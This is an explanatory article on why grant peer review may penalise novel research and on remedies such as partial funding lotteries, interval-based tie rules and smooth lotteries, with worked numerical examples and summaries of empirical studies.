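# Funding lotteries, person-based grants and other remedies for conservative peer review

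## Why grant review is said to reject novel work

Most research funders choose which scientists to fund through grant peer review, in which other scientists read and score the applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of the field for the figure that grant peer review governs more than 95% of the money in academic medicine. Scientists have complained for decades that it favours safe extensions of known work over unfamiliar ideas, including ones that turn out to be right. To counter this, some funders draw lots among acceptable proposals, some fund a person instead of a project, and some let a staff expert, or one reviewer holding a "golden ticket", overrule the panel.

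In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant to fund three projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) recount the case in *NIH Peer Review*. The reviewers liked the two projects that built on his earlier work but unanimously disliked the third, in which he planned to alter a chosen gene in a mammalian cell by introducing DNA that would find the matching sequence in the genome and replace it. NIH funded the application but urged him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the technique, called gene targeting, worked, and the reviewers of his renewal application began their report, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the mice that gene targeting had made possible.

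Capecchi reports in *Gene Targeting* that the reviewers thought it very unlikely that the new DNA would ever find its matching sequence, and concluded that the experiments were not worth doing. They were not far wrong about the odds, but they were wrong to conclude that the experiments were not worth trying. In the mouse stem cells he later used, random insertions outnumbered correct ones by about a thousand to one, and he succeeded because he had chosen a set-up that could detect very rare events.

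NIH also paid for the work, because Capecchi used money awarded for two projects that the reviewers did like. When the prize was announced, Berg (2007), in *Statement from Jeremy M. Berg*, put one NIH institute's support for Capecchi and his fellow laureate Oliver Smithies at nearly $20 million since 1968. The story shows that a panel can be unanimous and wrong about a new idea, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens, because projects that applicants drop on reviewers' advice generally go unreported.

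### From application to funding line

Capecchi had applied for an R01, the standard NIH project grant, which funds a specified plan of work. R01s make up about half of NIH's grant spending. Azoulay and colleagues report that in 2012 the average award was $1.7 million over three to five years, and about one application in five succeeded.

NIH sends each application to a panel of scientists in related fields, called a study section, and three members read it closely. When Stephan and Franzoni described the procedure in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (2023), these three rated the application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: the importance of the problem, the soundness of the method, novelty, the skills of the team, and the place where the work would happen. Each also scored its overall impact. The panel discussed only the applications with the better average impact scores,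 roughly half of them, and then every voting member gave a final score. NIH converted the average final score to a percentile, where lower is better, so that scores from different panels could be compared. Staff then funded applications from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

In panel review, experts score proposals, someone combines the scores, and the highest-ranked proposals win funding until the money runs out. That cutoff is called the funding line. Most proposals have similar, middling scores, so a small change in a proposal's mean score moves it across the line. Some proposals below the line are false rejections, which are sound proposals that would have succeeded.

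Reviewers can wrongly reject a good proposal for two reasons. One is noise, where a different and equally qualified panel would have chosen otherwise. The other is a novelty penalty, where every panel makes the same mistake of scoring a proposal lower because it is unfamiliar, though it is as sound as its rivals.

A reviewer's score, with higher meaning better, can be modelled as q − p + e, where q is the proposal's real merit, p the penalty for unfamiliarity and e that reviewer's personal error. Averaging the scores of k reviewers with independent errors shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√k but leaves p unchanged. Bigger panels therefore reduce noise but not the novelty penalty. They may even make things worse for new work, because a small, erratic panel lets some of it through by luck and a large, reliable one with the same prejudice never does. Capecchi's reviewers all agreed,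 so noise is an unlikely explanation in his case.

### How much of the ranking is noise

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, measured how far Australian health research grants depended on who happened to sit on the panel. They had the individual scores for 2,705 proposals from 2009, of which the country's National Health and Medical Research Council had funded 620. To simulate slightly different panels, they repeatedly drew scores at random from those each proposal had received, putting each score back before the next draw, so that some members counted more than once and others not at all. This gave each proposal a range of ranks, which they compared with the funding line to see whether it crossed.

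Of the 620 funded grants, 59% fell below the funding line in some of the draws. Only 255 proposals (9% of the total) were above the line in every draw, and 1,662 (61%) were always below it. In the least consistent panel, one proposal's rank ranged from fifth best to last.

The 59% includes every grant that lost its place in even one draw, so it does not mean that three grants in five were decided by chance. But the method also misses some of the noise, because the imaginary panels consist of the same people, who had heard the same discussion, usually led by two assigned spokespeople. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more.

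An American experiment came closer to that comparison. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications under a close copy of NIH's procedure. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, individual reviewers were consistent in their own scoring but differed from one another in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

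Discussion increased agreement within review panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement among four mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

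NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some at once and some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment is therefore evidence only that reviewers cannot tell excellent applications from good ones. They seem better at telling good applications from bad ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases among the poorer applications but only 33–35% among the top-scoring ones. This difference matters for lotteries, which rely on experts to remove unfit proposals and on chance to choose among the rest.

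The largest data set comes from Norway. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and, after exclusions, estimated what share of the variation in scores reflected differences between applications rather than between reviewers or circumstances. This share, called reliability, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. Averaging reviews raises it, so that if one review has reliability r, the mean of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With the numbers of reviewers these funders used, the average scores had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, another of the four funders, would need fourteen. Not all of the disagreement is a defect, since experts who always agree may be too alike to catch each other's oversights.

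*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union research programme, reports very high agreement among the experts (usually three) on each proposal and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. The American experiment, however, found no agreement among reviewers of uniformly good applications. The two studies may have measured different things, since reviewers who give every proposal a high mark agree with each other without telling the proposals apart.

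### Evidence for a novelty penalty

Finding an error that reviewers share requires measuring how novel each proposal is and checking whether scores fall as novelty rises. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues did this in an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's medical keywords, or pairs of those keywords, were new to the literature. More novel proposals received worse evaluations, and the most novel ones accounted for the effect.

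*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) brings together several later studies with similar findings at other funders. The most informative covers ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score in the same call. Given an overall success rate of 21.4%, this is a relative reduction of 7 to 9%. The penalty is modest and seems to arise in the panel meetings.

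Lane and colleagues (2022) offer a plausible mechanism. In their field experiment, which Stephan and Franzoni summarise, reviewers tended to lower their score after learning that a colleague had given the proposal a lower one, but there was no sign that they raised it after seeing a higher one. Exchanging opinions therefore only lowers scores, and a proposal that gives critics more to object to will lose more.

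Franzoni and Veugelers report that applicants to the European Research Council with a history of highly novel publications were less likely to be funded, even though the council exists to support high-risk, high-gain work. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, except those at top institutions. At NIH, scientists who took more risks during their first grant period had a renewal rate 4% to 9.5% lower. Differences between NIH grantees and scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute fit the same pattern but have other possible causes. Rejection also appears to make scientists more cautious, since junior applicants whom the European council turned down went on to publish less highly novel work. If so, the proposals that reach a panel are already less novel than the ideas their writers started with, and changing how the panel chooses will not directly recover the ideas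 that were never submitted.

It is much harder to establish whether reviewers penalize novel proposals that are as sound as conventional ones. Novel work fails more often. In chemistry, studies of previously unexplored relationships were more likely both to achieve high impact and to fail, and their expected rewards were small. A reviewer who gives such a proposal a lower score may therefore be predicting its prospects correctly. The Novo Nordisk comparison comes closest to holding soundness fixed because it matches proposals on the reviewers' own scores, though a panel may learn something in discussion that those scores missed.

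The demand for early results also makes it harder to tell whether reviewers object to novelty itself. Azoulay and colleagues write that NIH applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before applying. Reviewers of protein-structure grants had a saying, "No crystal, no grant". Such a rule most disadvantages work that nobody has begun, even though it isn't aimed at novelty.

Reviewers also do not necessarily disagree more about new ideas. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied peer review at 49 journals and found that reviewers disagreed to a similar extent at every level of novelty. Journal reviewers judge finished papers rather than plans, so the finding may not apply to grant review. It still gives reason to doubt any remedy that treats a divided panel as a sign of an original proposal.

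### What the scores predict

Both faults would matter less if the ranking reliably picked the most productive work, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same study section in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The last figure counts against the complaint that panels are conservative, because it suggests they were better at identifying future highly cited papers than work that was merely solid.

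Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variance in citations. They also calculated how often a grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half. The result was 0.54, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Of 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations. Wang notes that Lauer and colleagues (2015) obtained a similar 0.52 when they tested whether rankings at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute could identify which of 6,873 grants would yield a paper in the top tenth for citations.

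These results conflict less than they appear to. Part of the drop occurs because excluding poorer scores weakens any correlation. The rest comes from the enormous spread in citations. The median grant in Li and Agha's sample received 116 citations, while the mean was 291 and the standard deviation 574. A 15% shift in the average matters across thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in choosing between two proposals on either side of the cutoff. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers might as well identify the top fifth of proposals and let chance, or the funder's priorities, decide among them.

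### A test for the remedies

Citations per grant cannot show whether a remedy addresses the original complaint. A stricter test is whether the remedy funds work that ordinary ranking would have rejected, that was new, and that later held up. A lottery fails this test if it picks only proposals the panel would have funded anyway, as does a scheme that funds unusual ideas if none of them hold up. Capecchi's third project passes easily. The reviewers wanted him to drop it, nobody had done it before, and by the mid-1990s biologists had used the method to work out what more than 300 genes do in living mice.

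Few cases are that clear, mainly because funders rarely learn what became of the work they turned down. Stephan and Franzoni point out that NIH does not give researchers access to unfunded applications. When outside researchers do get data, it usually includes outcomes only for funded work. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett and colleagues (2018) could study 227 successful applications out of 2,063. A correlation between scores and results among funded proposals is a weak test of the ranking, because most low-scoring proposals were rejected. The few that were funded are not a random sample, since someone chose them for a reason.

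Li and Agha acknowledge that they could not observe rejected proposals. They think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because funded grants with better scores tended to have better results. This inference assumes that the same relationship holds below the funding cutoff and for unfamiliar proposals as well as familiar ones, but a panel could rank conventional work very competently and still reject most unconventional work.

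The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute enough money to fund 165 R01 grants that had ranked below its usual funding cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. Wang cites a comparison by Danthi and colleagues (2015), who found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per dollar. So quality does not drop sharply at the cutoff. It is not known how many of the 165 grants were novel, or how many of their findings were right.

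Novelty is hard to measure. The usual indicators are based on unusual pairings of journals in a paper's reference list, unusual pairings of keywords in its text, or words that had not appeared before. These indicators measure only how unusual the work is, and a muddled proposal can be as unusual as a brilliant one. Franzoni and Veugelers stress that this sort of novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breakthrough. The most-cited papers contain mostly conventional combinations and a few unusual ones.

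The studies provide less evidence about correctness than about any other part of the test. They use publication counts, which measure output, and citations, which measure attention and can go to a mistaken paper as well as a sound one. Neither measure requires anyone to repeat the experiment. Both are also biased against novel papers, which take longer than others to become highly cited and tend to appear in less prominent journals. Li and Agha counted publications over a five-year window. An evaluator who did the same after Capecchi's 1980 application would have missed the 1987 demonstration in mouse stem cells, which Capecchi credits with drawing other laboratories into the field.

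## How a funding lottery works

A funding lottery leaves some of a panel's decisions to chance. In 1998 Greenberg proposed leaving all of them to chance by abolishing review panels and drawing lots among qualified applicants. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, trace today's debate to that proposal but know of no funder that has tried it. Every lottery they found in use was a partial lottery, in which experts remove unfit proposals and chance decides among some or all of the rest. Some of these leave so little to chance that they hardly differ from ordinary panel review.

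### Four ways to draw lots

In a tie-break, the panel ranks proposals as usual and the funder pays for them from the top down. The funder draws lots only if there isn't enough money for all the proposals tied at the cutoff. Suppose there is money for ten grants, eight proposals are ahead, and the next five have the same score. The funder draws two of the five, so each has a 40% chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Research Council of Norway and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council have used tie-breaks in some of their schemes.

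When a funder draws from all fundable proposals, reviewers only decide whether each one is good enough, and every proposal that passes has the same chance, including one that every reviewer loved. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the usual procedure, in which experts screen short applications to remove weak or ineligible ones and the funder then picks at random until the money runs out. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy run draws of this kind.

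In a lottery with a bypass, the panel's top-rated proposals win grants directly, and the funder draws lots among the other fundable ones. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, the Austrian Science Fund and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation have used this design. The share of grants awarded by lot can vary widely. A funder with 20 grants to give might draw lots for only two of them or for as many as 18, with the panel choosing the rest.

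In a lottery-first scheme, applicants submit short expressions of interest, the funder draws lots, and only the winners write full proposals for a panel to review. Applicants who lose the draw have therefore wasted little effort. The funder also knows in advance how many reviews it will need, because it sets the number of winners, as *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* points out about a German scheme.

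A funder could also give some proposals better odds than others. Feliciani and colleagues found no funder that had done so by 2024, but several of the newer designs described below depend on unequal odds.

### Simulated accuracy and fairness

Feliciani and colleagues used computer simulations to compare panel review, the tie-break, the bypass, the draw from all fundable proposals and the full lottery. Each run had 100 proposals, each with an ideal score, the one its panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge. The panel's actual score was the ideal score plus random error and a bias λb, where b is a feature of the proposal that should not count, and λ is how much weight the panel gives it. They had in mind features such as the applicant's gender, but b could just as well be familiarity, in which case λ measures the novelty penalty.

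Each procedure was judged on accuracy (how closely its decisions followed the ideal scores), freedom from bias (how little its decisions followed b), and evenness (how widely the grants spread when the same competition ran 100 times).

In the baseline case the panel had a mild bias and funded half the proposals. More chance generally meant less accuracy, less bias and a more even spread, but the size of the change varied greatly between designs. The tie-break was almost identical to panel review in accuracy and bias. The draw from all fundable proposals was about as fair as a full lottery and more accurate. The bypass's results depended on the share of awards left to chance. With 10% it behaved like panel review, and with 90% like an open draw. Feliciani and colleagues found no literature that explained or evaluated any funder's choice of that share.

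When only a quarter of proposals could win and the bar for entering the draw was higher, the draw from fundable proposals became clearly more biased than a full lottery. A strict filter makes the result depend more on the panel's judgement, including its prejudices.

The simulation measures accuracy against the judgment the same panel would reach after unlimited study. This limits what it can show about novel work, because funding an unfamiliar idea that is right counts as a mistake if the panel would still dislike it after that study.

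### The Swiss interval rule

Exact ties are rare when scores are decimal averages, but few people believe a panel can tell a 4.61 from a 4.60. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) therefore developed a rule that treats proposals as tied when their scores are too uncertain to separate them.

The method starts with a statistical model that splits each score into the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and noise. The model is used to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of each rival's probability of being at least as good. For example, if a proposal has two rivals, with a 30% and a 60% chance of being at least as good, its expected rank is 1.9. Each proposal also has an interval that contains its true rank with 50% probability.

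Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, restate the selection step as a short algorithm that works with any estimates and intervals. For k grants, with higher estimates better:

1. Sort the proposals by estimate. The k-th best estimate is the provisional funding line.
2. Fund every proposal whose whole interval lies above the line.
3. Reject every proposal whose whole interval lies below it.
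4. Draw lots for the remaining grants among the other proposals, at equal odds.

Here is an invented case with six proposals and three grants.

| Proposal | Estimate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 4.8–5.6 | funded |
| B | 4.9 | 4.5–5.3 | draw |
| C | 4.6 | 4.2–5.0 | draw |
| D | 4.5 | 4.1–4.9 | draw |
| E | 4.4 | 4.0–4.8 | draw |
| F | 3.8 | 3.4–4.2 | rejected |

The third-best estimate is C's, so the line is 4.6. A's interval lies entirely above the line and F's entirely below it. The intervals of B, C, D and E all contain 4.6, so these four enter a lottery for the two remaining grants, each with a 50% chance. Plain ranking would have funded B and C and rejected D and E.

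Wider intervals put more proposals in the draw. If each interval extended 0.15 either side of its estimate, A and B would be funded outright, and C and D would enter a draw for one grant. If each extended 0.9 either side, all six proposals would be in the draw. Heyard and colleagues call their choice of 50% intervals political, because lotteries are controversial and they wanted to keep the draws small.

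The draws are small. Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to a February 2020 competition for postdoctoral fellowships, in which five panels discussed 79 middling proposals and could fund 32. The panels for the humanities, social sciences and biology would have needed no draw. The panel for medicine and the panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics would each have held a draw among four proposals for two fellowships, so chance would have decided four of the 32 fellowships.

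Heyard and colleagues also simulated panels of ten reviewers and 50 proposals whose true order they knew. Their model recovered that order better than plain averages did, with a mean squared error in rank of 3.7 against 4.3, but this result covers only the ranking, not the lottery that follows. Goldberg and colleagues later simulated competitions in which some reviewers were harsher than others. They found that funding the top proposals by the model's ranking did about as well as the Swiss draw, while funding them by raw average did much worse. So most of the Swiss draw's benefit seems to come from correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers.

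### Why randomize at all?

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder never needs to randomize if it has a full probability model of how quality and scores arise and wants the best result on average. Some fixed choice always does at least as well as any lottery, because a lottery's expected value is an average over the sets of proposals it might pick, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. Suppose the Swiss model gave C a 45% chance of truly belonging in the top three and E a 35% chance. Each time the draw gave E a grant that C could have had, the expected number of top-three proposals funded would fall by 0.1.

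The proof is correct, but it counts only the value of the chosen proposals and leaves out any time that a draw saves a panel. It also assumes that the model is right. The Swiss model uses only scores, so if every reviewer marks down unfamiliar work, the model treats the lower scores as a sign of low quality.

Goldberg and colleagues argue that real funders do not have a trustworthy model, and that their intervals often show only which proposals might be better than others. Such a funder can still guard against the worst case by choosing at random. Suppose two proposals have overlapping intervals and there is money for one grant. If the funder simply picks one, it may pick the worse one, whereas a coin toss gives the better proposal a 50% chance, whichever it is.

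Their method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), extends the coin toss to any number of proposals. It considers every ranking consistent with the intervals and assigns the proposals probabilities of winning, p₁, …, pₙ, that add up to k. For any given ranking, the sum of pᵢ over the top k proposals is the number of them that will be funded on average. MERIT chooses the probabilities that make this number as large as possible under the ranking where it is lowest. A final adjustment ensures that a proposal never wins if another proposal, whose interval lies entirely above its own, loses. An open draw from all fundable proposals does not guarantee this.

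For the six proposals above, the intervals allow the true top three to be A, B and F, or C, D and E (intervals that just touch count as overlapping). Together, these groups contain all six proposals. The six chances of funding add up to three, so the chances for at least one group must total 1.5 or less. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 1.5 deserving winners on average. Plain ranking, which picks A, B and C, guarantees only one, because the true top three might be A, D and E. MERIT can reach 1.5 by giving A and B a 75% chance each and C, D and E 50% each, but the Swiss draw also reaches 1.5, so MERIT does no better in this case.

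MERIT helps more when some intervals are much wider than others. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, one proposal has an interval from 0 to 1 and an estimate of 0.5, and the only other proposal has an interval from 0.1 to 0.2 and an estimate of 0.15. The Swiss rule selects the first outright, although the intervals don't show that it is better, while MERIT gives each an equal chance.

Using review data from the Swiss foundation and two large machine-learning conferences, Goldberg and colleagues found that MERIT did about as well as the Swiss rule on average and better in the worst case. In one data set, MERIT's guaranteed share of true top proposals was 0.19 higher. On the Swiss foundation's own data and intervals, the two rules were nearly the same, with 3.4% of proposals in the draw under MERIT and 3.7% under the Swiss rule. Under both rules, adding a grant can lower an applicant's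 chances. When Goldberg and colleagues raised the number of Swiss grants from 89 to 90, some applicants' odds under the Swiss rule fell from 75% to 52%. They prove that no rule can always achieve the best worst case and also avoid this defect.

According to their paper, a funder can widen the intervals to allow for a known prejudice, such as one against highly original ideas, if experiments have shown roughly how large it is. This may be the most useful part of the paper for novel work, because nothing else in either method corrects a penalty that all reviewers share. Suppose that F is novel and that reviewers are known to mark such work down by up to half a point. F's interval would then run from 3.4 to 4.7 and include the line. Under the Swiss rule F would join the draw, and five proposals would each have a 40% chance of receiving one of two grants.

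### Smoother odds

Lotteries are meant to make tiny differences in score matter less, but an ordinary partial lottery only partly achieves this because it has sharp cutoffs between rejection and the draw, and between the draw and certain funding. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested the Swiss rule and MERIT on real reviews and found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of funding by more than 30 percentage points.

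One proposed requirement is that a lottery be smooth, meaning that if one score changes by some amount, the changes in all applicants' chances add up to no more than a fixed multiple L of that amount. The Clipped Linear Lottery meets this requirement by funding a proposal with estimated score u with probability wu + b, cut off at 0 and 1. The funder chooses the slope w, and b is set so that the probabilities add up to the number of grants. A steeper slope moves the lottery away from equal chances for everyone and towards plain ranking.

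With a slope of 1 and three grants, b comes to −4.1 for the six proposals:

| Proposal | Plain ranking | Swiss rule | MERIT (one solution) | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 0% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| E | 0% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deserving winners guaranteed, on average | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

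Suppose F's estimate rises slowly from 3.8 to 4.2 and its interval moves with it. Under the Swiss rule, F has no chance of funding until the top of its interval reaches 4.6, when its chance jumps to 40%. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, its chance rises gradually to 8%.

Under a smooth rule, weaker-looking proposals sometimes win, which lowers the total estimated quality of the funded proposals. Goldberg and colleagues prove that their rule keeps this loss close to the lowest possible. In the worst case it loses at most k(1 − k/n)D/2L compared with plain ranking, where n is the number of proposals and D is how strongly the estimate reacts to a single score. For most practical values of L, no smooth rule can guarantee a loss smaller than (1 − k/n) times that bound. They suggest MERIT for a funder that distrusts the numbers on the review form, and the Clipped Linear Lottery for one that mainly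 wants to limit the influence of any single reviewer.

### When a few results matter most

A common argument for lotteries is that scientific returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results account for much of the total impact, and that nobody can predict which. This seems to imply that a funder should spread its money widely. In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) tested how predictable research performance is, using data on about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions. They scored each researcher by publications, average citations and most-cited paper over five years, and checked how well the scores predicted the next five. The scores were useful but imperfect predictors, and were weakest for citations.

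They then searched for the budget split that would have produced the most impact. The best fixed rule spent nothing on broad exploration and concentrated the money as heavily as the search allowed. The best lottery funded five of the 4,400 people.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados attribute this to heavy tails and partial predictability, but their measure of success may explain more of it. They multiplied each researcher's share of the money by that researcher's later score and summed the results, so a tenth million given to the same person counts as much as the first. Any such sum is largest when all the money goes to whoever has the highest expected score, with or without heavy tails. They are still right that a funder that wants exploration must make it a separate goal, because maximizing expected impact won't produce it.

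In one biased lottery, the chance of picking a researcher with score s is proportional to exp[(1 − α)s/ατ]. Raising α or τ makes the odds more equal. With both at 0.5, someone at the top of the scale (s = 1) is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked first as someone at the bottom (s = 0). The scores are for people with a publication record, so the formula would do little for a newcomer with a strange idea.

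### What the entry filter does to novel work

In every partial lottery except a lottery-first scheme, a panel first decides which proposals enter the draw, and it can still penalize novelty at that stage. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can fund 20, and that 10 of the 100 are both novel and sound. If reviewers dislike novelty so much that each of the 10 has only a 5% chance under ordinary ranking, the funder can expect to support 0.5 of them.

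In a lottery version of this example, the panel chooses a pool of 40 proposals and the funder draws 20 at random, so each has an even chance. If six of the ten novel proposals (60%) get into the pool, the funder can expect to support three of them. If only one (10%) gets in, the expected number is 0.5, the same as without the lottery, even though half the proposals in the pool win by luck.

In general, if a fraction f of N novel proposals enters a pool of P, and the funder draws G grants, the expected number of novel winners is NfG/P. A lottery is expected to fund more novel proposals than ranking only if f is greater than rP/G, where r is a novel proposal's chance of being funded under ranking. Here that threshold is 10%.

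Making the filter too loose can also reduce the number of novel proposals funded. If the panel let in 80 proposals, including nine of the novel ones, the expected number would fall from 3 to 2.25, because more proposals would be competing for the same 20 grants. The ideal filter removes unsound work regardless of how familiar it is. Letting some proposals bypass the lottery also weakens its effect. If 15 of the 20 grants went directly to the panel's favourites, none of them novel, the six novel proposals would compete with 19 others for the last five grants, and the expected number funded would be 1.2.

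A lottery-first scheme only moves the panel's bias against novel ideas to a later stage. A draw for 40 places would treat novel ideas like any others and let through four of the ten on average, but the panel would then judge their full proposals. If it approved fewer than one in eight of them, fewer novel ideas would be funded than under ordinary ranking.

The 5% figure is deliberately harsh. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the relative reduction was only 7 to 9%. With that penalty, ranking would fund about 1.8 of the ten, and a lottery would help only if more than 37% of the novel proposals entered the pool. Lotteries help most where the prejudice is strong, but a strong prejudice is also likely to affect the filter.

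### The case for drawing lots

Avin (2018) recounts in *Mavericks and Lotteries* that the idea of funding science by lottery arose independently in several fields. Some supporters want to save effort, some want fairness, and others want more unconventional research.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue for a lottery at NIH. NIH designed its review system when it could fund more than half of the applications it received, but by 2016 some of its institutes were funding about a tenth. When money is this scarce, a single poor score is often enough to keep a proposal from being funded, so individual reviewers' prejudices matter more. Fang and Casadevall would therefore have reviewers only identify the meritorious applications, and a lottery would choose among them.

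Some proponents of funding lotteries compare them to investing in an index fund instead of paying someone to pick stocks. In one study of 2,862 investment funds, only two stayed in the top quarter for five years running. The comparison is loose because grant proposals have no market price. A share's price already reflects much of what investors know, so a random share is usually a fair purchase, but a random proposal may be bad.

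Choosing which proposals to fund is also expensive. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, reports that scientists spent an estimated 550 working years writing proposals for one Australian funding round in March 2012. That time was worth about 14% of the funder's budget. A new proposal took 38 days on average, and spending longer on it had no detectable effect on its chances. Avin also suggests thinking of a panel as a machine that reliably accepts a few proposals, reliably rejects many, and treats the middle group almost at random. A lottery for that group would do much the same thing more cheaply and make the randomness explicit.

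Avin borrows a design from Boyle, who in 1998 applied it to the exam that once decided which English eleven-year-olds went to academic grammar schools. A quarter of them got in. Boyle put the exam's total error at 26% and concluded that only the top 5% had clearly earned a place and only the bottom 55% had clearly missed one. The other 40% would enter a graduated lottery, divided by score into four bands that each hold a tenth of all candidates. The school authority (or the funder, in a grant lottery) draws three-quarters of the lowest band, adds them to the next band, draws three-quarters of that combined group, and continues upward. A child in the top band has a 75% chance of a place, and one in the lowest band has about 32%. The Clipped Linear Lottery works similarly, but the chances rise along a straight line instead of in steps.

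### Objections

Statisticians who commented on Boyle's proposal objected that an imperfect test is better than a lottery. If the test's errors are random, the candidate with the higher score is more likely to be the better one, and a lottery ignores that information. Boyle replied that a test may stop predicting success above a certain level, that it may be biased against talents it does not measure, and that a group of people chosen for the same strengths may do worse than a mixed one. Avin thinks these replies are stronger for science than for schools, because there is no good evidence that grant scores predict success at any level and original thinkers may score badly by established standards.

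Wang provides some evidence for the statisticians. Among 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, those with the best average scores later did better in citations than a random selection, whether the share taken was small or large. So the scores still carried information below the cutoff. Funders usually draw from a narrower group that has already passed a quality test, where scores probably carry less information. Citations also don't show whether a novel paper was right. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that a lottery doesn't lower quality, especially one that draws from a large pool.

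Goodwin, another commentator on Boyle, thought the lottery was too narrow. People just outside the border zone are almost indistinguishable from those just inside it, so fairness would seem to require widening the zone repeatedly until it includes everyone. Avin answers that this matters more for schools, which are supposed to provide equal opportunity, than for science funding, where a small zone is more efficient. A sloping lottery also largely avoids the problem, since the odds near the edge are close to zero.

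Applicants who lose may want a fuller explanation than that they had the same chance as everyone else. Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, argues that equal chances are not enough and that the result must also be one that could easily have gone the other way. A properly conducted draw meets that condition. The Swiss foundation draws its papers from a glass jar in public.

Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, supports the idea but thinks that agency staff and politicians find it unpalatable, and recalls that a former head of Australia's main medical research funder publicly derided it. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* also doubts that governments will agree to allocate money by chance, and warns that applicants may develop their ideas less thoroughly if luck decides who gets funded. Supporters see this as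 time saved. Who is right depends on whether the weeks spent on a proposal improve the research itself.

A gap in funding can do disproportionate harm to large research groups. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* mentions this drawback of lotteries, and also criticizes research on new ways of funding science for mostly ignoring whether the resulting findings can be replicated.

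### AI-written proposals

Large language models have made the practical argument for lotteries more urgent. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that the share of proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships has fallen from about 20% to about 5%. They argue that, because of AI help, how well a proposal reads no longer indicates how good its science is. Reviewers therefore face many applications that look excellent, and the fine distinctions they draw already amount to a lottery. Bulla and Mikula suggest that funders consider running an actual lottery instead.

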